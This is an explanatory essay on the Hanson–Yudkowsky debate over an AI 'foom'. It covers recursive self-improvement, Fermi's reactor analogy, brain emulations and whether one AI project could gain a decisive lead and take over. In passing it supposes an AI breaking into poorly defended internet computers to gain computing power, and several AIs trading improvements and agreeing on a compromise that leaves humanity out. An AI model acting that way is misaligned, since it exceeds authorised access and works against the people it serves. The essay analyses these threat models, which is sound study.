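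In the second case the speed of growth depends on how much has accumulated, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky did not think solving an equation like this could describe a real self-improving AI. He used it to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue once a process's output starts to feed back into it.

He then applied the idea to the whole history. In his account, constant selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and brains that then stayed the same had produced technology that grew exponentially or a little faster. In a self-improving AI, the brain is part of the technology it improves. He concluded that progress should either fade out almost at once or explode into a foom. Progress at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called a "keyhole".

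That last inference is weaker than the step before it, because many laws of diminishing returns lead to something in between. For example, if an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of its current ability, its ability grows with the square of time. Progress then speeds up without exploding, and whether people can keep up depends on how fast the AI works.

The flat half of the prediction means that an AI could be unimpressive for a long time. Telling a weak AI to improve itself would be like telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Human programmers would have to do the work until the AI could make improvements large enough to lead to more. Yudkowsky thought other things might also set off a jump, such as an insight like calculus that makes a whole class of problems easier at once. An AI that expected its planned changes to take fifty years might also break into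 many poorly defended computers on the internet and gain far more computing power overnight.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky based his picture of the threshold on the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a sports stand in Chicago in 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of them split further atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, his team drew out a control rod step by step. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until at the last step it kept rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase.

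For AI, let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. When k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Total improvements from one |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

With k at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain about 117 improvements. The individual steps are nearly the same whether k is 0.99 or 1.01, but the process stops only at 0.99.

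One of Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement with k below 1 was an optimizing compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code. If this makes it 20 percent faster, it can use the time saved to find a few more improvements. In his simplified figures, it is 24 percent faster after the second round and 24.8 percent faster after the third, and it never passes 25 percent. The first row of the table shows this case.

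Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, was more ambitious. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It started with advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped it remove bad rules.

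The model assumes that one can count improvements in a common unit and that k stays the same from round to round. The reactor roughly meets these conditions because one split uranium atom is much like another. Yudkowsky acknowledged that software is different, because an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent something new each time. He therefore did not expect smooth exponential growth, and suggested asking only about an AI's average k.

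A single average doesn't show how k changes between rounds. Suppose k starts at 1.5, well above the threshold, but falls by 10% each round as the easy improvements run out. The rounds grow at first, then shrink, and the total comes to about 20. An explosion requires k to stay above 1. Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that it might is the hominid evidence, since evolution kept finding better brains without slowing down. But that evidence stops at the human level and comes from a blind search. Yudkowsky acknowledged that returns might change just beyond the observed part of the curve, or that intelligent search might meet diminishing returns where blind search had not. He considered these small loopholes.

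The model also leaves out how long each round takes. With k at 1.0006, the size of a round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which Fermi's pile completed in two minutes. If each round of AI research took a day, the same doubling would take a little over three years, so an AI could pass the threshold and still improve slowly. A takeoff in weeks requires either k well above 1 or very short rounds.

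Yudkowsky could not estimate either number. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that the Fermi story supported Hanson's side, because Fermi had used a well-tested theory to predict the critical layer in advance. Another reader replied that Hanson's rough line through a few historical events was not a well-tested theory, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either.

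### What history can support

Most of the hominid premises are about the past, and biologists can check them against evidence such as the two genomes and dated fossils. The claim that selection was constant is harder to check. Yudkowsky had heard both claims that brain evolution accelerated and challenges to them, and he didn't try to settle the matter.

Yudkowsky's general theory of search is even harder to test. For example, it suggests that sex should have made evolution faster, but he could not say what the fossils should show as a result. There might be more new species because adaptation sped up, or fewer because sex keeps a population's genes mixed together. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his abstractions to. Yudkowsky answered that the precision he needed depended on the question. Predicting a doubling time requires a close fit to the data, but he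 only wanted to know whether AI progress was likely to fall within the narrow range that allows a gentle takeoff.

But calling that range narrow is a claim about recursive self-improvement, for which there is almost no historical evidence. In June, Yudkowsky had described his own case as "mere analogic reasoning". Compilers and Eurisko did work on themselves, but both levelled off. He had no example of self-improvement that became explosive, so that half of his prediction rested only on the theory and the comparison with apes.

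## The 2008 exchange: what each said against the other's comparison

By November 2008, Hanson had a trend but no settled explanation for it, while Yudkowsky had a causal account that he could hardly test. In the posts they reprinted, each attacked the obvious weakness in the other's comparison. The difference had come up shortly before at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view ought to produce numbers.

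### Extrapolating past a change in causes

Yudkowsky made his main criticism of Hanson's forecast on 18 November, in *The Weak Inside View*. He distrusted anyone who extended a pattern past a change in its causes. He would not have bet against extending Moore's law to 2015, with human engineers still doing the work, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. Even a trend whose causes stay the same can break, as house prices had just done when they fell after a long rise.

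He then asked why Hanson's transitions had happened, why they were similar in size, and whether the same causes were still at work. Without answers, he saw little reason to expect the next speed-up to resemble the earlier ones.

One possible answer to Yudkowsky is that the causes of growth had already changed in Hanson's series, from genes to human culture and then to industry, while the speed-ups stayed roughly the same size. The pattern may therefore be more reliable than Yudkowsky allowed, but three speed-ups are too few to show that it would hold after any change of cause.

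Yudkowsky would have liked a track record too, but he couldn't think of any past cases in which one person had extended a trend across a change in causes, another had reasoned about the causes, and the two had reached opposite conclusions. He relied instead on arguments that seemed to him overwhelmingly one-sided. For example, he argued that technology ought to advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, and that he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. This example doesn't count against Hanson, because Hanson also expected machine workers to speed up growth enormously. They disagreed about whether output would double in weeks or an AI's abilities would double in hours, and about how many people would share in the gains.

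### Choosing what to compare

Hanson replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He rejected the contrast between shallow analogies and deep causes, because every comparison keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest. He called this selection an abstraction and gave a hammer as an example. You need its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in the recoil to work out how hard it hits, but you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. You can learn nothing about the cost of carrying a hammer from a mask with a similar texture and colours, but you can learn a lot about how the hammer would look on a wall. Hanson judged an abstraction by whether its features suited the purpose, and claimed that those used in studies of innovation and growth suited the arrival of machine minds.

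Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that the hammer examples didn't support this. In each of them, someone examines the hammer itself rather than predicting what it will do by grouping it with other things, as Hanson had done with AI, farming and industry. He added that people find the relevant features by picturing causes. Hanson had said that volume and mass make a tool hard to carry, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still hard to carry. You notice that shape matters as soon as you imagine fitting the pin into a toolkit.

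Yudkowsky's other example was the death of Socrates. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know what the poison does to the connection between nerves and muscles. The second method could work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thought that only this method could have predicted the origin of life, since no earlier event resembled it, though he didn't claim he would have predicted it himself.

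Hanson then argued that Yudkowsky's scenario shared a pattern with the past transitions: growth suddenly speeds up because a new channel lets it feed back on itself, in a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge. Economists had long studied such systems. This is a better defence than the list of transitions alone, because it gives a reason for grouping them. However, economists had tested their ideas on economies run by people with ordinary human brains, so their success is weak evidence about the disputed case, in which the brains themselves change.

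As part of his criticism, Yudkowsky wrote on 24 November that economists mostly treat new discoveries as arriving from outside their models. Hanson and a commenter pointed him to Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* and the rest of a large literature on endogenous growth, which tries to explain where innovations come from. Yudkowsky retracted the claim and said he was reading the papers.

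### Testing Yudkowsky's theory on the growth record

Hanson had already tried to test Yudkowsky's theory in June, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they changed the process that searches for better designs. On this reading, growth should have sped up most when a new kind of search appeared, as with natural selection and later human culture. Changes within an existing search, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have sped it up much less, and everything else less still.

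The fossil record didn't fit the pattern well. A source Hanson used lists five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion years ago, more complex single-celled organisms 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.1 billion years ago, and many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. He counted perhaps two as changes within a search and none as a new kind of search. The beginning of human culture was far less noticeable than any of them. Hanson admitted that a poor fossil record might hide a real pattern.

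Hanson thought the evidence from human history was better. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors, but Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing and scientific thinking also looked to him like the wrong causes for farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought it more likely that people had slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

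If changes to the search process had mattered less in the past than Yudkowsky supposed, they might also matter less for AI. Hanson pointed out that an AI might be able to rewrite every part of itself but lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of farming when listing major innovations, and that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the search process would cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no connection with such changes.

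Yudkowsky gave several answers in November. In *Observing Optimization*, he explained his distrust of growth figures and said that for natural selection he would prefer to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. He knew that biologists had struggled to measure evolutionary progress. In 1966 the biologist George Williams had questioned the usual measures, using the liver fluke as an example. This supposedly simple parasite has a far more complex life cycle than a frog, passing through a series of quite different bodies in water, snails, grass and sheep.

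Yudkowsky also gave a reason why changes to the search process are rare in the record. Under natural selection, a change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. A designer who plans ahead doesn't have this restriction, so the rarity of such changes in the past is little evidence of how much an AI could gain by making them on purpose.

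A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion of Hanson's post, added that the growth rate might not rise at once, because writing improves the methods people use to make discoveries, and better methods take time to lead to more goods.

These answers are reasonable, but if growth figures can't count against Yudkowsky's theory, they can't support it either. Hanson also gave some ground, accepting that changes to the search process might well be bigger than the average innovation. He added that other features mattered, such as how many new designs an innovation brings within reach.

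### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November debate with a puzzle about an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the tools form a loop in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the help is strong, all three can improve quickly. Such bursts usually end soon, and Hanson thought no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

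UberTool, Hanson's hypothetical company, plans to keep its best tools to itself and use them only to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The plan is much the same as a foom, except that human engineers make the improvements.

The next day, in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, he described Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers as a set of tools to make people's thinking more effective. He saw that computer tools could improve one another unusually fast, and he knew in some detail what they would look like. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

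If a small group with the right insights could pull away from everyone else, Engelbart's group was a good candidate, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a trip into the future to see modern software would have helped the group much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

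Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI. After reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, he took the case more seriously and answered it in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but blamed the limits of the tools. He argued that most thinking happens in brain circuits that people cannot observe or alter. A computer makes it easy to move paragraphs around, but the writer still has to find the argument. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent.

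Engelbart's team also depended on technology made by others. If a group produces 1 percent of the technology it uses and becomes 50 percent more productive, its technology advances only about 0.5 percent faster, because the other 99 percent still improves at the old pace. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, k was far below 1. He thought the outcome would have been very different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

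Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was undervaluing computers by supposing, as a generous guess, that they gave people a 10 percent advantage at some tasks. He asked whether an office worker with modern software was only 10 percent more productive than one with the equipment of 1950, even at making better software. He also asked why only changes to a mind's design should count as "recursive", when many inventions had opened up something new for people to improve. Yudkowsky replied that the important gains were those that people could reinvest in still better tools, and that most office work produced no such gains.

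Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. If he failed because his tools didn't change the mind itself, an AI that redesigns its own thinking would avoid this problem. But if progress needs a vast number of small insights, the AI would still have to find them all, and a large community may find them faster.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where intelligence comes from. Douglas Lenat, who built the self-improving program Eurisko, had concluded from its failure that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible, and wrote in *I Heart Cyc* that if a program's design matters less than what it knows, a better design is less likely to cause a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge,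 only words that it could repeat, and that a chimpanzee's brain was far more sophisticated than Cyc.

In a February 2010 post, *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compared minds with cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Someone with a deep theory of cities could in principle design a far better one and make trillions. Hanson saw no reason to fear this, because cities work by getting many details right, and he thought minds did too. The comparison makes his view clear but gives little reason to accept it. Yudkowsky's evidence from the rise of humans supported the opposite view.

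### Why humans displaced the other apes

Hanson explained the human lead over chimpanzees differently. Commenting on *Surprised by Brains*, he wrote that a species boundary is a severe barrier to useful genetic information. Our ancestors could not pass a crucial brain improvement to chimpanzees. He had argued in June that innovations among humans also spread by copying.

Human brains can still be better under this explanation, but even a very valuable innovation gives only a modest lead if rivals can copy it. The rise of humans is then poor evidence that one AI project will overpower the rest, unless learning from one another is as hard for AI projects as it is for separate species.

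Yudkowsky thought the barrier would return in a new form, because the decisive improvements would be better thinking algorithms and faster hardware, which humans can't install in their own brains. Hanson asked why the improvements would not spread to other AIs, and why an AI would use them for war when it could trade.

In a comment on *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky replied that AI projects differ so much in design that they would have little of use to exchange. He added that sharing might not help people anyway, because several AIs could trade improvements, advance together and agree on a compromise that left humanity out. This is a strong reply, because Hanson's evidence about copying concerns competitors who can use what they copy. An improvement that leaks from one AI to another may keep either from dominating without helping people who cannot use it.

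Their disagreement about copying was also about how self-sufficient a leading project could be. Hanson had argued in a 1999 essay, which he quoted in *Dreams of Autarky*, that people who write about the future keep imagining independent colonies, factories and machines, even though the world's producers had grown more dependent on one another. A group that relies on thousands of suppliers cannot easily get far ahead of them.

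Yudkowsky agreed that this had held back any takeover by computer makers, but he thought future technology could reverse it. A factory that built its own parts from atoms and gathered its own energy would need few suppliers. If the researchers were computer copies of human minds running 10,000 times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead would give them almost a year of extra work.

He distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even when rivals share nothing. If it is steeper, sharing keeps rivals close together, while secrecy lets one pull away. If it is steeper still, one project may be able to take over even after everyone has shared. He expected advanced nanotechnology to fit the second case and AI the third.

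Hanson worried about what such talk might do. In *Total Tech Wars* he argued that people who expect a winner to take everything will stop cooperating, which can bring about the war they fear. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen in the middle case, but he thought AI would be dangerous whatever people expected. Hanson answered that a claim so far outside past experience needed a very good argument.

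### Emulations and the size of a lead

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before hand-coded AI. He took the slow progress of AI research at face value and accepted the view of most veteran AI researchers that success was many decades away. Trends in the relevant technologies suggested that emulation would take two to six decades. In *Emulations Go Foom* he predicted that dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, since he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. He expected most later cost reductions to come from many small improvements, which rivals would learn about through leaks.

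The researcher Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that even emulations might produce a runaway lead. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* he supposed that a company uses its emulations as researchers to make emulation cheaper. Let s be the research done so far, measured in years of one researcher's work, and h the amount of computing hardware. Let e(s) be the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which depends on the research done so far. Then

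ds/dt = h × e(s)

Suppose e rises in proportion to s and total research doubles every year. If the company then obtains ten times as much hardware, the total doubles about every five weeks. If e instead rises much more slowly than s because the easy savings run out, extra hardware still helps, but growth does not stay exponential. Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware by taking over a large share of its country's server farms.

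Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Emulations used for research are not free, because their owner gives up the income from renting them out, and other people with money could pay for research too. Shulman answered that as long as only one company knew how to make affordable emulations, it could get far more research for the same money than its rivals could. Hanson's objection works well once emulations are on the market, so the size of the lead depends on how long the company can keep its method secret and how much it can improve the method in that time.

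Yudkowsky regarded emulations as ordinary people made of a different material, and thought Hanson's scenario described the existing world running faster. He also saw a problem with the expected savings, since anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to make it smarter. He joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and concluded that most fooms might be slow, so anyone predicting a fast one had to explain why it would be an exception.

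### What they agreed on and conceded

Hanson drew up his list of seven agreements on 18 November, in *Setting the Stage*. Three of them concerned the importance of machine intelligence, its likely arrival within a century and the limited value of historical trends. The other four were these:

- Both hand-coding and brain emulation could work.
- Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
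- Mathematics and deep insights can be more powerful than fitting trends or drawing crude analogies.
- Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly", meaning that its aims would be good for people.

The post is also the source of the two probabilities for a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful, under 1 percent for Hanson and over 10 percent for Yudkowsky. The second was Hanson's impression of Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky gave no figure in his reply. He wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement* on 1 December that a fast and local jump was "likely" at some point in AI's development. That suggests a probability well above 10 percent and a wider gap than Hanson's numbers imply.

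Yudkowsky made his largest concession at the start, when he said his theory could suggest where progress should speed up, but not by how much. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could predict how long an AI would take to solve a problem, since that might depend on solutions nobody had yet explored.

On 30 November, in *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson explained what he still could not accept. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if one AI could soon take over the world, and nobody could stop others from trying to build it, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with an AI whose aims were known and carefully chosen. He also accepted that a mind's design could affect how fast it improved. But he doubted that anyone would soon find a design that made an enormous difference, or that one measure of "smarts" could describe the abilities of many different AIs. He also wondered whether an AI's makers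 could slow it down near human level to learn its aims.

The speed bothered Hanson most. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI's abilities might double in an hour, which is far shorter than a leading team's head start or the time its rivals need to react. Hanson's own forecast had the economy doubling in as little as a week. An hour is 168 times shorter, so Yudkowsky's figure, as Hanson understood it, would require about one more speed-up of the size found in Hanson's economic history. Hanson had even allowed that still faster growth modes might follow within a few years of the next one. But he expected each of them to spread through an economy, while Yudkowsky expected the whole acceleration to happen inside one project.

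Hanson asked for a detailed argument for that timescale. Over the next two days, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect an abrupt jump but no way to calculate its speed. Hanson commented on the first post that earlier growth had also opened new channels for further growth, and that they still had to decide which abstractions fitted an AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to describe the new feedback loop gave no reason to assume that the old trends would continue.

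## From blog posts to a formal argument, 2011 to 2017

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. Yudkowsky defended, and Hanson opposed, the motion that those who start an intelligence explosion will soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. They published the transcript with their blog posts, and much of it is about what made humans so much more powerful than chimpanzees.

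### Architecture and content at Jane Street

Hanson saw a choice between architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, everything the mind knows and can do. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with apes was evidence for architecture, for the reasons he had given in 2008. He added that there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better because they have more relevant experience. He compared a nearly human brain to a nearly correct telephone number, since dialing 90 percent of the digits correctly doesn't reach 90 percent of the person. He guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights, and admitted that this was mostly intuition.

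Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but he said nobody knew how much of this was due to brain architecture. Language had also let people accumulate discoveries. If a few humans with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because they would know so much more. He also thought chimpanzees could do many human jobs if they were willing to take orders, which few animals are. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson avoided the question, answering only that laboratories have many jobs that don't need much intelligence.

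On economic growth, Hanson repeated his 2008 argument that gains spread to those who copy the pioneers. Yudkowsky again replied that AI projects used little of one another's work. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies accept that employees will take secrets to rivals because the companies learn rivals' secrets the same way.

Both men conceded some points. Hanson described a case that fitted Yudkowsky's fears. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works is as capable as a person. If computing is already cheap when a team gets its first emulation to work, the team can immediately run many copies. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive then. Yudkowsky brought up Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10 percent faster than its rivals' would soon control the whole market. He then conceded that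 this would probably not happen in practice, since factories can differ fivefold in productivity and the worst still take ten years to go out of business.

Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards the count was 32 to 33, with many more undecided. Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such votes.

Four days later, Hanson wrote that the main issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking were, meaning how much a single one could achieve. He did not count the speed of silicon or the ease of editing software, because every AI team would have those. He also gave a fuller account of the apes, in which culture brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it, and language and free hands took humans past that point.

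His evidence was that the number of humans began to grow faster when they first appeared, but did not immediately jump. The same happened with farming and industry, and he inferred that all three changes had mainly improved the spread of innovations. This fits his growth modes, but population estimates for early humans are too poor to show whether there was an initial jump.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

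In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out his side of the argument at much greater length, and he was still appealing to the paper in 2021. He defined the central question as the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind, or a group of minds, can use its thinking ability to get larger, faster or better-designed brains. The return is the extra thinking ability it gains, which it can reinvest.

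He described three possibilities, using the multiplication factor k from his account of Fermi's reactor:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose the return is the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that invests a million units of work gets back 6 (using logarithms to base 10). If it reinvests those as well, its return rises only to about 6.000003.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually does more of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
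- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

Yudkowsky had left the length of a round out of his 2008 version of the chain reaction analogy. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without them k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced in the next round, would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons appeared, and it doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

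For an AI, waiting for a new chip factory corresponds to the late neutrons, while rewriting its code or renting more computers corresponds to the immediate ones. Short rounds matter a great deal because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour, if reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year. Yudkowsky still could not say how fast an actual takeoff would be. He thought an AI might take anywhere from seconds to years to improve itself to superintelligence.

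Yudkowsky also identified his objection to Hanson's forecast with what economists call the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, American policymakers relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the Federal Reserve tried to use it, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a forecast should rest on causes that will stay the same when the policy changes. Yudkowsky likewise wanted AI forecasts to rest on models of what produces growth instead of extensions of growth curves.

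Moore's law was his example. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, then 9, then 4.5. The total for infinitely many doublings is 36 months. In continuous form, with S for speed and r a constant,

dS/dt = r × S²

Like Roodman's, this curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite time. Yudkowsky used the figure of 36 months only to illustrate his 2008 point that faster engineers should make faster progress, and did not believe the figure itself.

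### What hominid brains show

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms, its methods of processing information, rather than its size. He reasoned that organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if quadrupling the brain's size had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, into a modern human, the change would have taken much less than five million years.

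Brain size is still useful evidence because brains use a lot of energy, about 20 percent of the body's total in humans. If an extra unit of energy did more for an animal's reproductive success in the immune system than in the brain, selection would shift energy towards the immune system until the two gains were about equal. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy, and more thinking brought little further benefit, the brain should shrink. But hominid brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

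This is good evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It doesn't show how large the returns were, and it may not hold near the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and Yudkowsky allowed that the benefits of intelligence, or of brain size, might have levelled off recently.

Yudkowsky also put dates to his 2008 argument that hominid evolution had not slowed down. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If equal improvements had become ten times as hard, the later interval should have been about 32 million years. An obvious objection is that these dates only mark named fossils, and nobody knows whether the two improvements were equal. Yudkowsky replied that brain size has grown at a steady or slightly increasing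 rate, and that tools and throat shapes seem to show the same pattern. But he had just argued that brain size was not the main improvement, so it is a poor measure of the one that matters most.

A more serious difficulty is that selection for intelligence may have strengthened, as Yudkowsky had allowed in 2008 and now thought almost certain. Steady progress might then have required more and more selection, which would mean that returns were falling. He answered with two standard results from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carrier's average number of offspring by a fraction s in a population of N individuals, then

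chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 × ln(N) / s

For a population of 100,000, with 20 years to a generation, these give:

| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | about 15,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 | about 150,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 76,753 | about 1.5 million |

A mutation with a very small advantage will almost certainly disappear, and if it does spread, that takes a large part of human prehistory. Since human brains evolved, the mutations that improved them must have brought reasonably large advantages, however strong selection was.

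This is only a lower bound. The advantage of each new mutation could have fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, and selection could still have favored them all. The bound also applies to reproductive success, not thinking ability. Yudkowsky noted that if hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny improvement in cleverness could bring many more offspring. Evolution would then continue even as the improvements in thinking got smaller, but an AI working on a scientific problem would not get this extra benefit from small improvements.

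Humans' lack of close competitors gave him another reason to doubt that returns fell steeply. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none is far more poisonous than all the others. But humans may have had close competitors and displaced them, as Hanson's account of culture would predict.

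Yudkowsky applied this to AI by relying on his earlier claim that designers with foresight should have an easier time than blind selection. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless, whereas an engineer can plan the whole wheel. Selection had a long head start, though, and he conceded that it was hard to infer from this how long AI would take. He also listed an observer selection effect as a problem with the evidence, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to notice how hard it was.

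### Culture and other one-time gains

The hominid argument also depends on how much of the human advantage comes from individual brains. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can share what they learn. To the extent that numbers and communication account for the advantage, there is less for better brains to explain.

Yudkowsky set out this objection by supposing that a civilisation's success depends on how much its members can build on one another's work. A thousand individuals who can pass on 1 percent of what they learn might achieve more than a hundred million who can pass on nothing. But it doesn't follow that a thousand who pass on everything would beat a hundred million who pass on 1 percent. If they wouldn't, most of the gain came from going from passing on nothing to passing on something, and an AI that communicates better than people can't repeat that step.

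He replied that communication is not enough by itself, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He added that humans may have barely crossed the communication threshold. People cannot copy a complete skill into someone else's head or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, while AIs might do both. He also argued that if speech had already brought most of the gain, it is hard to explain why such rapid progress followed printing.

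Another possible one-time gain is generality. Perhaps a mind that can think about abstract subjects at all can eventually think about anything, which would leave no further generality to gain. Yudkowsky found this much less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

He was willing to believe that humans had crossed important thresholds, but not that they had crossed all of them. That is reasonable, though given his uncertainty, they may also have crossed them all. He acknowledged that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such one-time gains. Comparing humans with apes therefore cannot show how many thresholds remain, which is close to the question Hanson had asked at Jane Street.

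### Chess, chips and the economy

Yudkowsky compared the hominid record with other cases in which people or machines had put effort into better thinking, and they did not follow one pattern. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives only a steady rise in playing strength, and better programs made a much larger difference. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. A lead of 500 points corresponds to scoring about 95 percent against the weaker player.

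Research spending at the chip maker Intel grew exponentially over the decades, but the power of its chips grew faster. World output has grown roughly exponentially and faster than population. The number of scientific papers is also growing, but Yudkowsky suspected that exponentially more research now brings only a constant amount of progress each year.

Yudkowsky argued against choosing the chess record to predict a fizzle or Intel's to predict an explosion. All these facts are true, so a good theory has to explain how the result depends on what one invests in. He roughly ranked adding more minds as the least valuable investment, making minds larger or faster as more valuable, and improving their design as the most valuable. On this ranking, hominid evolution is stronger evidence than economic growth, because the economy grew while brain design stayed nearly constant.

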